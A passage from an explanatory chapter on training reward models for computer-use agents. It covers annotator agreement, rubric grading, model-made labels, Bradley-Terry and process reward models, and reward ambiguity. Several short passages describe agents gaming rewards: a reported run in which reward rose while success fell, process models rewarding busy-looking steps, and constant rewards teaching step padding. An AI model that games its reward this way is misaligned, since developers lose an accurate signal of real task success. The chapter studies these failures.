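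Suppose Ann and Ben each judge 100 attempts. They both accept 30 and both reject 50. Ann alone accepts another 12, and Ben alone accepts another 8. Then $p_o = 0.80$. Ann accepts 42% and Ben 38%, so by chance they would both accept $0.42 \times 0.38 \approx 0.16$ of the attempts and both reject $0.58 \times 0.62 \approx 0.36$. That gives $p_e \approx 0.52$, and

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

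A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Now suppose the agent succeeds less often. Ann and Ben agree on accepting 2 attempts and rejecting 78, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They still agree on 80% of attempts, but $p_e$ is now 0.79 and kappa is 0.05. Because kappa depends on how often the agent succeeds, comparing kappas from different datasets can mislead.

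Kappa also doesn't measure whether the annotators are right. If Ann and Ben both overlook the filters, they agree perfectly. Agreement also depends on the question being asked. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators classified 50 unsafe trajectories. They matched the final labels 80–88% of the time on what harm resulted, but only 60–72% of the time on how the agent had failed.

When the two experts disagreed on a label, Fan and colleagues had them talk until they reached a consensus, while *OSReward* sends disputes to more experienced reviewers. A majority vote is quicker but doesn't record why anyone dissented. Discussion can uncover a missed detail, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that annotators who exchange views may anchor on each other or give way to avoid conflict. It therefore makes sense to record each annotator's independent verdict before any discussion.

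### Rubrics that go wrong

A rubric can record more about an attempt than a single verdict can, but it can also go wrong in more ways. Rosset and colleagues found several of these problems while building the Universal Verifier, Microsoft's rubric-based grader for computer-use agents. A language model writes criteria for the task, and further model calls score the recorded attempt against them. The team estimates that better rubrics alone produced about half of the verifier's gain in agreement with people.

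Early rubrics contained invented criteria that the task did not ask for. One task asked the agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its artists on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the three invented criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

Rubrics also penalized a single error many times. Another task asked for the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth correctly. The improved verifier deducts points for the wrong choice but not for the lookup, because it scores each criterion by what was reasonable given what the agent had concluded by then.

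When a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the attempt, it fitted the criteria to whatever the agent had done. The verifier now writes the rubric from the task alone, before any model receives the attempt.

Fan and colleagues made the opposite choice. Every step that depends on an earlier error also gets -1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If the agent mistakes the 250 g bag for a 500 g one, puts it in the basket and pays, Fan and colleagues would mark all three steps wrong, whereas Rosset and colleagues would penalise only the misreading. Penalising all three avoids rewarding the agent for efficiently carrying out a bad plan, but penalising only the misreading makes it easier to see where the plan went wrong. Developers can use either rule, but they shouldn't mix labels from both in one training set.

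### Process, outcome and blame

The verifier's process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} e_i}{\sum_{i \in A} m_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the number of points earned on criterion $i$, $m_i$ is the maximum, and $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, "If no 500 g organic bag is in stock, tell the user" is left out of both sums when the shop has that bag.

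Suppose the coffee rubric gives 5 points for choosing the right bag, 2 for putting it in the basket, 2 for buying nothing else and 1 for paying. An agent that leaves the filters ticked earns 8 out of 10. When Rosset and colleagues need a yes-or-no process label, they count 0.8 or higher as a pass, so this attempt would just pass on process. They judge the outcome separately, by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This attempt fails on outcome because the user ends up with filters she said she didn't want.

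The two labels can differ because some failures aren't the agent's fault. Rosset and colleagues don't deduct process points for uncontrollable failures, such as the missing login described earlier, a CAPTCHA (a test to keep bots out) or a sold-out product, provided the agent reports the problem clearly. They do deduct points for controllable ones, such as choosing the wrong product, claiming something the screenshots contradict or giving up after one try. Telling the two kinds apart takes judgement. If the coffee is sold out in one shop, for example, an annotator has to decide whether the agent should have looked in a second.

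To find evidence in a long recording, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant few for each. It scores the attempt twice, first from the text of the agent's actions alone and then with the screenshots, because a difference between the scores can reveal an unsupported claim. One typical attempt with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

To test the verifier, the team released CUAVerifierBench, which has human labels for both process and outcome. In its first part, in-house experts labelled 140 attempts. The verifier accepted only 1% of the attempts the experts had marked as failures, while the graders from two existing benchmarks, WebVoyager and WebJudge, accepted 45% and 22%. Switching both graders to GPT-5.2, the model the verifier uses, cut those rates to 10% and 7%, but they then rejected many more good attempts. The verifier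 also rejected 32% of the attempts the experts had marked as successes. These results probably overstate the verifier's accuracy, because the team used the same 140 attempts to choose between versions of it.

### What happened when annotators saw the verdict

The second part of CUAVerifierBench contains 106 attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, supplied the annotators. They began with ten practice cases, and at least two of them judged each attempt. They gave their own verdicts after seeing the task, the unscored rubric and the recording. They then saw the verifier's scores and reasoning and said whether they agreed.

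| Outcome labels | Before seeing the verifier | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa between annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Kappa between verifier and annotators | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Accepted by annotators, rejected by verifier | 62% | 35% |
| Rejected by annotators, accepted by verifier | 5% | 4% |

Annotators agreed with each other slightly more often afterwards, but their kappa fell because they were rejecting more attempts. This raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to 63% (inferred from the kappa formula).

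Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes, they base this on a kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs, but calculated from labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's output. On labels given independently of that output, the verifier's kappa is 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators. Their claim holds up better for process, where the verifier's kappa on independent labels is 0.43 and the kappa between annotators is 0.45.

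Annotators changed 34 of their individual outcome judgements (16.6%) after seeing the verifier's reasoning. They changed 31 from success to failure, and 33 of the 34 changes brought them into agreement with the verifier.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result until the verifier flagged a cheaper car visible on the page. In another case, the agent had listed normal-sounding services for a UPS location, but they appeared in none of the screenshots. Anyone can check claims like these against the recording.

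There are also reasons to suspect deference to the verifier. It typically errs by rejecting good attempts, and almost all the changes were towards rejection. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how crowd workers checking facts respond to an AI assistant. Workers who saw its verdict and reasoning did better than unaided workers when the assistant was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. Workers who saw only the evidence it had found, mostly quotations from web pages, improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right and did no worse when it was wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people checking facts cared most about the underlying evidence, with or without an explanation.

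Browserbase's annotators saw a verdict with reasoning, which is the riskier combination, but they had already committed to their own view, and earlier studies suggest that this reduces over-reliance. The published figures can't show how many of the 31 new failures were real. To find out, researchers could have new annotators judge those attempts without seeing the verifier's output, or insert some deliberately wrong verdicts and count how many annotators accept them. Until then, the labels from before annotators saw the verdict are the fairer test of the verifier, and the later ones are useful as a list of attempts to recheck.

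### Labels made by models

Developers often have a model do the annotating, which is known as AI feedback, mainly because of the volume of work. The 267,000 step scores that o4-mini produced for WebSTAR would have taken people about 4,450 hours at a minute each. Models also label consistently, but that does not make their labels accurate. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, report that two models labelling the same agent recordings agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Most pairs of people agree less than that, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which had one model label 1,000 failed attempts twice, notes that this measured repeatability, not whether the labels were correct.

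Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as step annotators and found that they favored positive labels and struggled to tell harmless exploration from error. A reward model trained on such labels will learn to be lenient. Collecting more labels won't help, because they will have the same bias. Models may also judge text from their own family more leniently, which is a reason to use an annotator from a different family than the agent.

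*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) asked experienced data scientists to check the errors that model judges had flagged in attempts at customer-service and coding tasks. The best judge located the error correctly in about 88% of cases but explained it correctly in only about 65%. The data scientists checked only flagged errors, so the study doesn't show how many errors the judges missed.

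Having people review a model's labels may not save much time. The checkers in *Counsel* needed 20 to 30 minutes per attempt, about as long as *MAADBench* gives for an ordinary human annotation. In a controlled experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled the themes of conversation excerpts. Those who saw a model's suggestions were no faster, and their labels moved towards the model's. The model then scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that annotators who saw a model's explanations agreed more with the model and therefore more with each other. High agreement among assisted annotators is thus weak evidence that they are right. Fan and colleagues' experts agreed on 89.1% of steps (a kappa of 0.767), but both could consult labels from the same three models. Their final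 labels matched each model's only 67–72% of the time, so they weren't simply copying, though seeing the same labels may still have raised their agreement.

Developers can produce some labels without an annotator by inserting a known fault into a working run, so that they know exactly where it went wrong. This method covers only the faults that somebody thought to insert.

### Which attempts to label first

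Few teams can afford to have people label everything. Jain and colleagues gave people only the sentences that their AI fact-checker was least sure about. They ran the AI 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several crowd workers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the crowd was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to the crowd raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the workers the AI's evidence raised it to 91.3%.

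When the researchers repeated the test with more practised workers, that evidence no longer helped. Showing these workers the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them perform worse than they did alone.

Dividing work this way fails when the model is confidently wrong. A judge that is shown only the thank-you page will accept the order with the filters in all 50 runs, so no person will check it. People also need to check a random sample of the confident cases. That sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, which can't be estimated from the hard cases alone.

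A common way to choose training data for a reward model is to train several models and label the attempts on which they disagree most. Kaufmann and colleagues warn against choosing pairs just because the predicted preference is close to 50–50, since the two attempts are often equally good and people will find them hard to compare too. They also suggest avoiding near-duplicates and favouring recent attempts, because it helps little to refine judgements of behaviour the agent has abandoned. Choosing by disagreement usually beats choosing at random, but in some experiments random choice did about as well, so a team with a small budget can reasonably start with random choice.

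### When annotators want different things

Some disagreements remain even after all the annotators have seen the same facts and read the screen correctly. One annotator thinks the £7.20 bag is the less bad failure because the user said to add nothing else. Her colleague prefers the £6.40 bag with filters because at least it's the right coffee.

The Browserbase study suggests that differing standards explain more of the disagreement about process than about outcome. After annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, the number of attempts on which they disagreed fell from 22 to 18 for outcome, but only from 29 to 28 for process. If they had disagreed about process because they missed details, seeing the reasoning should have settled more of those disagreements. More likely, they had different ideas about how much effort or care to expect from an agent.

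Common ways of combining labels treat every disagreement as error. A majority vote discards the minority view. Some methods give more weight to annotators they estimate to be reliable, but as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, the basic version assumes that everyone has the same preferences. An annotator with unusual values will then look careless. Researchers have begun to model annotators with different reward functions, which avoids this problem, but developers must still decide whose reward the agent should follow.

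For computer tasks, developers often decide in the annotation guidelines what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues tell annotators to go by the user's main intention. Rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable, as is booking a table through a different website unless the user insisted on one, but adding a warranty the user didn't request is not. Other teams use different standards. When one of Rosset and colleagues' experts rechecked 30 attempts that *AgentRewardBench* counts as successful, the expert failed eight of them under these guidelines. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes and others may reflect different standards. The only way to tell is to read the annotators' reasons, so it helps to have annotators write them down, as *OSReward* does.

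### Pay and working conditions

Published accounts of agent annotation give little detail about pay. Rosset and colleagues report Browserbase's assurance that it paid annotators more than the local minimum wage, but give no amount. The *RideWay* annotators were employees and full-time interns in China and the United States who did the work during normal office hours, so the paper gives no hourly rate. The hours reported in *AgentHorizon* come from the vendor. The $20 an hour in *MAADBench* is an assumption used to compare costs, not a record of actual pay.

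Working conditions affect the labels as well as the annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues list fatigue, boredom and too many choices among the things that make judgements less reliable, and note that the order of the questions can change the answers. Long recordings make these problems worse. Time estimates also tend to be too low. Schroeder and colleagues advised their crowd workers to spend 20 to 30 minutes on the task, but the workers took 35 on average. When the pay for a job is fixed, each extra minute lowers the hourly rate, so an annotator who checks every screenshot earns less per hour than one who glances at the last.

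## Training the reward model

A reward model has to score attempts that no annotator has seen. Developers usually build one by modifying a language or vision-language model to output a single number, as Nakano and colleagues did for WebGPT. How they train it depends on the labels they collected.

### Scores from comparisons

A comparison contains a choice but no number. The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every attempt has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring attempt $A$ to attempt $B$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

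$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. With $w$ for the attempt the annotator preferred and $l$ for the other one, each pair adds this to the loss:

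$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

In the coffee comparison, the annotator preferred the attempt that bought only the £7.20 bag to the one that bought the £6.40 bag with the filters. Suppose the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives her choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. The slopes of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_w} = -(1 - 0.69) = -0.31, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_l} = +0.31$$

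Training moves against the slope of the loss, so the preferred attempt's score rises and the other's falls by the same amount. If training could shift the two scores directly by 0.31, they would become 1.51 and 0.09, the probability would rise to 0.81 and the loss would fall to 0.22. In practice, training adjusts the network's weights, so the scores of similar attempts change too.

If she had preferred the other attempt, the loss would have been 1.17 and the push 0.69 in the opposite direction. Labels to which the model gives a low probability have the most influence, and some of those labels are mistakes. If the model scores one attempt 10 points above another and the annotator accidentally clicks the lower-scored one, her mistake adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability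 to $0.9P + 0.05$. The same mistake then adds only about 3 to the loss and hardly moves the scores. A tie counts as half a vote for each attempt and pulls the two scores together.

### Scores for stretches of behaviour

An agent's attempt has many steps, and it is useful to know which of them earned the preference. Christiano and colleagues gave every step its own reward $\hat r$ and applied the same model to the sums over two segments, $A$ and $B$:

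$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t \hat r(o_t^B, a_t^B)\right)$$

Although the annotator judges the whole clip, the reward model scores each step. One comparison can't identify the decisive step, because training on it raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip equally and lowers the reward of every step in the other. Over many comparisons, a step like scrolling appears about as often in preferred clips as in rejected ones, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel. Paying with the filter box ticked appears mostly in rejected clips, so its reward falls.

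Summing the rewards assumes that the annotator doesn't care when things happen and that good moments can make up for bad ones. The second assumption suits a robot that is running better than an agent making a purchase, because nine sensible clicks don't make up for an order the user didn't want.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors needed three to five seconds to judge a pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Human labels were about as useful as labels computed from the true reward on some tasks, and half as useful on others. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score with a similar algorithm. This was because annotators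 favoured any progress towards overtaking, while the game gives points only for passing a car.

Christiano and colleagues also tested training the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward instead of learning from comparisons between clips. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, neither method was consistently better.

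### Success classifiers and video

When annotators have marked whole attempts as successes ($y=1$) or failures ($y=0$), developers can train a classifier to output a probability of success $p$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

This is an outcome reward model. Both coffee attempts above failed, so both have $y=0$ and training lowers both scores, whereas the comparison raised one. However, the classifier loses the information that one failure was less bad than the other.

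In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called ExeVRM on videos of the screen, with one frame captured after each action. It receives the instruction and the video but not the agent's actions or reasoning, so developers can use it on any agent. The training set has about 53,000 videos. Roughly 23,000 are human recordings from AgentNet, 7,000 come from the ScaleCUA dataset, and 23,000 show 30 agents attempting OSWorld tasks.

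The first two sources contain mostly successes, so the researchers created examples of failure. They showed GPT-5.2 part of a successful recording and had it write an instruction that was plausible for those screens but the recording did not fulfil. A recording of someone buying the 500 g bag becomes a failure when paired with the instruction "buy the 250 g bag". To fit long videos into memory at a readable resolution, the researchers discarded image patches from large uniform areas and patches that hadn't changed since an earlier frame.

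The 8-billion-parameter version of ExeVRM judged 84.7% of 789 test videos correctly, against 80.3% for ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. On videos of real agents' attempts, Seed-2.0 Pro did better, with 85.1% against ExeVRM's 82.5%. ExeVRM's overall lead comes from the other videos, where many of the failures are mismatched instructions like those it trained on. The agent videos matter most for training agents, but they cover only about ten tasks. Of the agent attempts that ExeVRM accepted, 14% were failures.

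Song and colleagues also conclude that video is better than one or two screenshots, but their evidence is weak. They compare their trained model, ExeVRM, with screenshot judges that had no such training. The published accuracy, precision and recall also imply that ExeVRM and the judges were tested on different sets of cases. On Mac and Windows recordings, about 75% of the screenshot judges' cases were successes, compared with 50% of ExeVRM's.

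### Scoring single steps

A process reward model scores each step. According to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), most of these models have dealt with mathematics, code or tables, where nothing outside the model changes. A line of algebra is usually either right or wrong, but Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that an agent's actions are often neither. The agent can undo a bad click with the back button, and a visit to a login page may be necessary even if it seems to lead away from the goal.

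They score an action by what it does to the chance of success:

$$Q^\pi(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R \mid h_t, a_t\right], \qquad A^\pi(h_t, a_t) = Q^\pi(h_t, a_t) - V^\pi(h_t)$$

For a task with a success-or-failure reward $R$ at the end, $Q$ is the agent's chance of success if it takes a given action and then carries on as usual. $V$ is its chance before it chooses an action. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, measures the progress made by the action. Suppose the agent completes the coffee task half the time from the search results. If adding the right bag raises its chance to 0.7, that action has an advantage of 0.2. If adding the 250 g bag lowers its chance to 0.35 (the agent sometimes notices the mistake), the advantage is −0.15.

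These chances have to come from somewhere. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, estimates them without human step labels, in a method also called AgentPRM:

1. The agent attempts the same tasks many times.
2. For each history and action, the program collects every attempt that passed through that point and averages the results. If 20 attempts added the £6.40 bag and 14 of them succeeded, the target is 0.7.
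3. The reward model learns to predict these targets, using the classifier's loss with 0.7 in place of a 0 or 1.
4. The agent trains against the reward model, and the process starts again, because the new agent has different chances of success.

Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model served as both agent and reward model. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, reached 76.1% with prompting alone. The paper describes 10,000 attempts per round, but a later comparison attributes the first round's result to 70,000 attempts.

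Another common method restarts the agent after every step of a recorded attempt and samples continuations from there. With 16 continuations per step, a 20-step attempt needs 320 more. Xi and colleagues avoid this by temporal-difference learning. They collect 16 complete attempts per task, then use the model's own estimate for each step to help set the target for the step before it. Information about the final result gradually works its way back to the early steps. Their loss also has a second term for progress. With $M_t$ for the model's score and $\hat Q_t$ for its target, each step adds

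$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t - \hat Q_t\right)^2 + \beta\left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\right]^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. They tested the model on 100 WebShop tasks with a 3-billion-parameter agent that kept its eight most promising partial attempts and tried eight next actions from each. It completed 76.0% of tasks, compared with 57.0% when an outcome model guided the same search. A model trained on sampled continuations reached 70.5% but needed 1.9 times as much sampled text. With only 100 tasks, the 5.5-point gap between the two process models could easily be chance.

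### Writing reasons before the verdict

In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model for web browsing from human demonstrations. They treated each demonstrated action as the preferred choice for its screen, and up to five different actions proposed by other models as rejected choices. This gave about 40,000 pairs of steps. A different action isn't always wrong (clicking the search box first works as well as typing straight into it), so they used rules to filter out some of the valid alternatives.

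Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals from the instruction. At each step, it writes feedback on the proposed action and then decides for each item whether the agent has achieved it ("yes"), hasn't ("no") or is partway there ("in progress"). The training loss is the ordinary one for language models, $-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$, where $y$ is the feedback followed by the verdict and $x$ is everything the model was shown. The verdict therefore depends on the feedback written before it. For a checklist of $L$ items, the reward is

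$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\right]$$

Suppose the coffee checklist has three items. For "find the right bag", the probability of "yes" is 0.9 and the probability of "in progress" is 0.1. The same two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6 for "put it in the basket", and 0 and 0.1 for "pay for that bag alone". If "in progress" counts as half a "yes", the items score 0.95, 0.40 and 0.05, and the reward is their average, about 0.47.

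Leaving out either the checklist or the feedback made the rewards substantially less accurate. Training on the same data with the Bradley-Terry loss also reduced accuracy substantially, especially on websites absent from the training set. Choudhury found no such difference between Bradley-Terry and classification losses in ALFWorld, so the advantage over Bradley-Terry may come from the written reasoning rather than from a general weakness of comparisons.

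In the main test, GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at each step of 165 web tasks and Web-Shepherd picked one. The success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.5%. When GPT-4o-mini picked the action itself, using a checklist, the rate was only 24.2%. Web-Shepherd sometimes misjudged what an action would lead to, for example by giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the answer. Other mistakes came from the checklist, which sometimes required a filter that the website didn't have. Readable feedback makes such errors easier to find, though the written reasons may not be what determined the judgment.

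### A small scorer for candidate actions

A reward model that writes out its reasons at every step is slow. *IntentScore* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer with only 13 million adjustable parameters, which takes less than a millisecond per action. One part turns the screen, instruction and recent history into a vector (a list of numbers), $\mathbf{s}$, and another turns a proposed action and the agent's stated reason for it into a second vector, $\mathbf{a}$. The score is $f = \mathbf{s}^\top \mathbf{a}/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a learned scale, and it is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.

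The training data were 398,828 steps from AgentNet. At first, the researchers trained the model only to match each correct action to its own screen among about a thousand others. This taught it which actions belong on a screen but not which are right. Before division by $\tau$, correct actions scored 0.613 on average and incorrect ones 0.611. They then added a margin loss,

$$\max\left(0,\; m - f(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}^+) + f(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}^-)\right)$$

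which is zero only when the correct action $\mathbf{a}^+$ beats the incorrect one $\mathbf{a}^-$ by at least $m$. The averages moved to 0.701 and 0.655.

The finished model, IntentScore, picked the correct action in 97.5% of test pairs. When it chose among three actions that an agent proposed at each step, the agent's success rate on OSWorld rose only from 45.2% to 52.1%, or about 25 more tasks out of 361. When the agent's own language model chose instead, the success rate was 45.8%.

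Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between the model's 97.5% test score and the seven-point gain on real runs to unfamiliar action formats and to errors that build up over a run. The test was also easier than a real run. The wrong action in each test pair came from the step just before or after, so the model had to distinguish between actions such as "type the search term" and "press Enter". On a real run, it has to choose between proposals that may all be sensible at that step. In a third of steps, the proposals were effectively identical.

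The paper's evidence against simpler classifiers is also hard to interpret. A binary classifier got 7.3% of the test pairs right, far below the 50% that guessing would give. That looks more like the result of ties or a fault in the set-up than a weakness of classification.

### Outcome rewards compared with process rewards

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the conventional comparison between outcome and process reward models. Process models need more expensive labels than outcome models, but they are harder to hack and give feedback at every step instead of sparsely. The evidence from agents supports the claim about feedback better than the claims about label cost and hacking.

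Credit assignment means working out which actions deserve the reward or the blame. An outcome label doesn't show which action was the mistake, whereas a good process model gives a low score to pressing "pay" with the filter box ticked. A process model can also catch a mistake before it does damage. Kim and colleagues point out that an agent can't book eight non-refundable flights and let an outcome model choose the best one.

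Choudhury's and Xi's methods label steps using computation instead of human annotators, so step labels aren't always expensive. Both methods still need a reliable judgment of whether each attempt succeeded. If a failed attempt is marked as a success, that error carries over into the step labels. People who label the steps directly can catch such errors.

An agent can exploit an outcome model once per attempt, usually by reaching a final state that looks right, but it can exploit a process model at every step and collect rewards for looking busy. In one of Choudhury's runs, where the reward model had learned from 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate eventually fell from 82% to 70% while its process reward kept rising. He also trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether they would disagree, which would have signaled exploitation, but all their scores rose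 together.

Outcome models can also fail when the search widens. With Xi and colleagues' smallest agent, going from two partial attempts to eight cut WebShop success from 19.5% to 8.0% under an outcome model, but raised it from 30.5% to 62.5% under their process model. This may be partly because the search needs scores for unfinished attempts, which outcome models aren't designed to provide. On this evidence, a process model is better for choosing the next action, but deciding whether the task was done still requires an independent check of the outcome.

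### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Developers who have demonstrations but no judgements can still infer a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does better than anyone else. Choudhury writes it as a contest between a reward $r$ and the agent's policy $\pi$, with $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator:

$$\min_\pi \max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r(h,a)] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(h,a)]$$

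Training adjusts the reward model to widen the gap between the demonstrator's score and the agent's. The agent then trains on the new reward to close the gap, and the two steps repeat. When the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, any reward function scores them equally.

Adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses a classifier as the reward model. The classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that it classifies as the demonstrator's. Unlike plain imitation, this method trains the agent in situations it reaches itself. But the reward depends on the agent the classifier was trained against. Once the agent imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the classifier can do no better than chance, and its output no longer distinguishes good actions from bad.

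Choudhury's version, InversePRM, classifies pairs of consecutive steps as the demonstrator's or the agent's. The reward for a step equals the drop in expected future reward from that step to the next, $d = Q(h,a) - \gamma Q(h',a')$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$ for the demonstrator's steps and $-\log(1-\sigma(d))$ for the agent's. (The published formula has the wrong sign on the second part, presumably a misprint.) The 10,000 demonstrations came from a larger model that completed 91.0% of the ALFWorld tasks. After two rounds, the agent completed 86.6%, compared with 63.4% for plain imitation of the same demonstrations. One weakness is that the method treats all the agent's actions as negative examples, including the good ones.

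All of these methods aim to match the demonstrator, which is a problem when the demonstrator is mediocre. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a 2018 project by Ibarz and colleagues that combined demonstrations with comparisons by assuming that people's attempts are always preferable to the agent's. This works early in training, but once a shopping agent finds a cheaper bag that the human shopper missed, the label preferring the human's attempt is wrong.

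T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward from imperfect demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It cuts short pieces from pairs of demonstrations, treats the piece from the better one as preferred, and trains on the summed Bradley-Terry loss given above. The resulting reward reflects what improved from the worst demonstrations to the best, and it can give a still higher score to behaviour that nobody demonstrated. On Atari games and simulated robots, the trained agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Such gains depend on the learned trend still pointing in the right direction beyond the best demonstration, which the rankings can't confirm.

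### Why data never fix the reward uniquely

Even with unlimited data, several rewards can fit equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which differences between them each kind of data leaves undetermined, and when those differences matter.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which choice the reward model predicts, because only the gap between scores counts. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 predict the same choice as 1.2 and 0.4. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to average zero. If every attempt has the same number of steps, a constant added to each step's reward raises every total equally, so the optimal behaviour stays the same. The constant matters when attempts vary in length. Adding 1 per step gives a 40-step purchase 20 points more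 than an equally good 20-step one, so the agent learns to take unnecessary steps. Subtracting 1 per step can teach it to give up early. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the length of every attempt, though they did so to keep early endings from revealing the task.

Potential-based shaping also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. It assigns a potential $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ of the environment and adds the change in potential to the reward:

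$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When these rewards are added up over an attempt of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel:

$$R' = R + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the attempt is over, the return of every attempt from the same starting point changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The attempts therefore keep their order, so comparing complete attempts can't identify which $\Phi$ the reward contains, but comparing short clips can if the clips start or end in different states.

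Suppose the potential is 1 while the right bag is in the basket and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 1$. Adding the bag gives a reward of 1 and removing it gives −1, so an agent that adds and removes it ten times gets a total of 0. A process reward that gives 1 for each correct addition and 0 for each removal would give that agent 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes process reward models as a direct application of potential-based shaping, with its guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The guarantee covers only potential-based rewards added to a correct outcome reward, so it doesn't apply to a model that simply marks steps as right or wrong.

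Other ambiguities are harmless until the environment changes. Suppose card payments in the training shop succeed nine times out of ten. A reward of 1 for a completed payment and 0 for a failed one averages 0.9 per attempt. A reward of 0.9 for pressing "pay by card", whatever happens next, has the same average, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour and fit the same demonstrations. They lead to different behaviour in a shop where half of all card payments fail but a slower bank transfer, worth 0.8 under either reward, always works. Under the first reward, paying by card now averages only 0.5, so the agent should switch to the transfer. Under the second, it is still worth 0.9, so the agent keeps pressing the card button.

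More demonstrations from the first shop wouldn't separate these two rewards, but a single comparison between a completed payment and a failed one would, because only the first reward scores them differently. Shaping, by contrast, stays harmless in the new shop because the potentials cancel along any path. If the new shop has a one-click "buy now" button that appears in none of the training data, the reward model will still score it, but there will be no label to check that score against.

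## Testing the reward model before an agent learns from it

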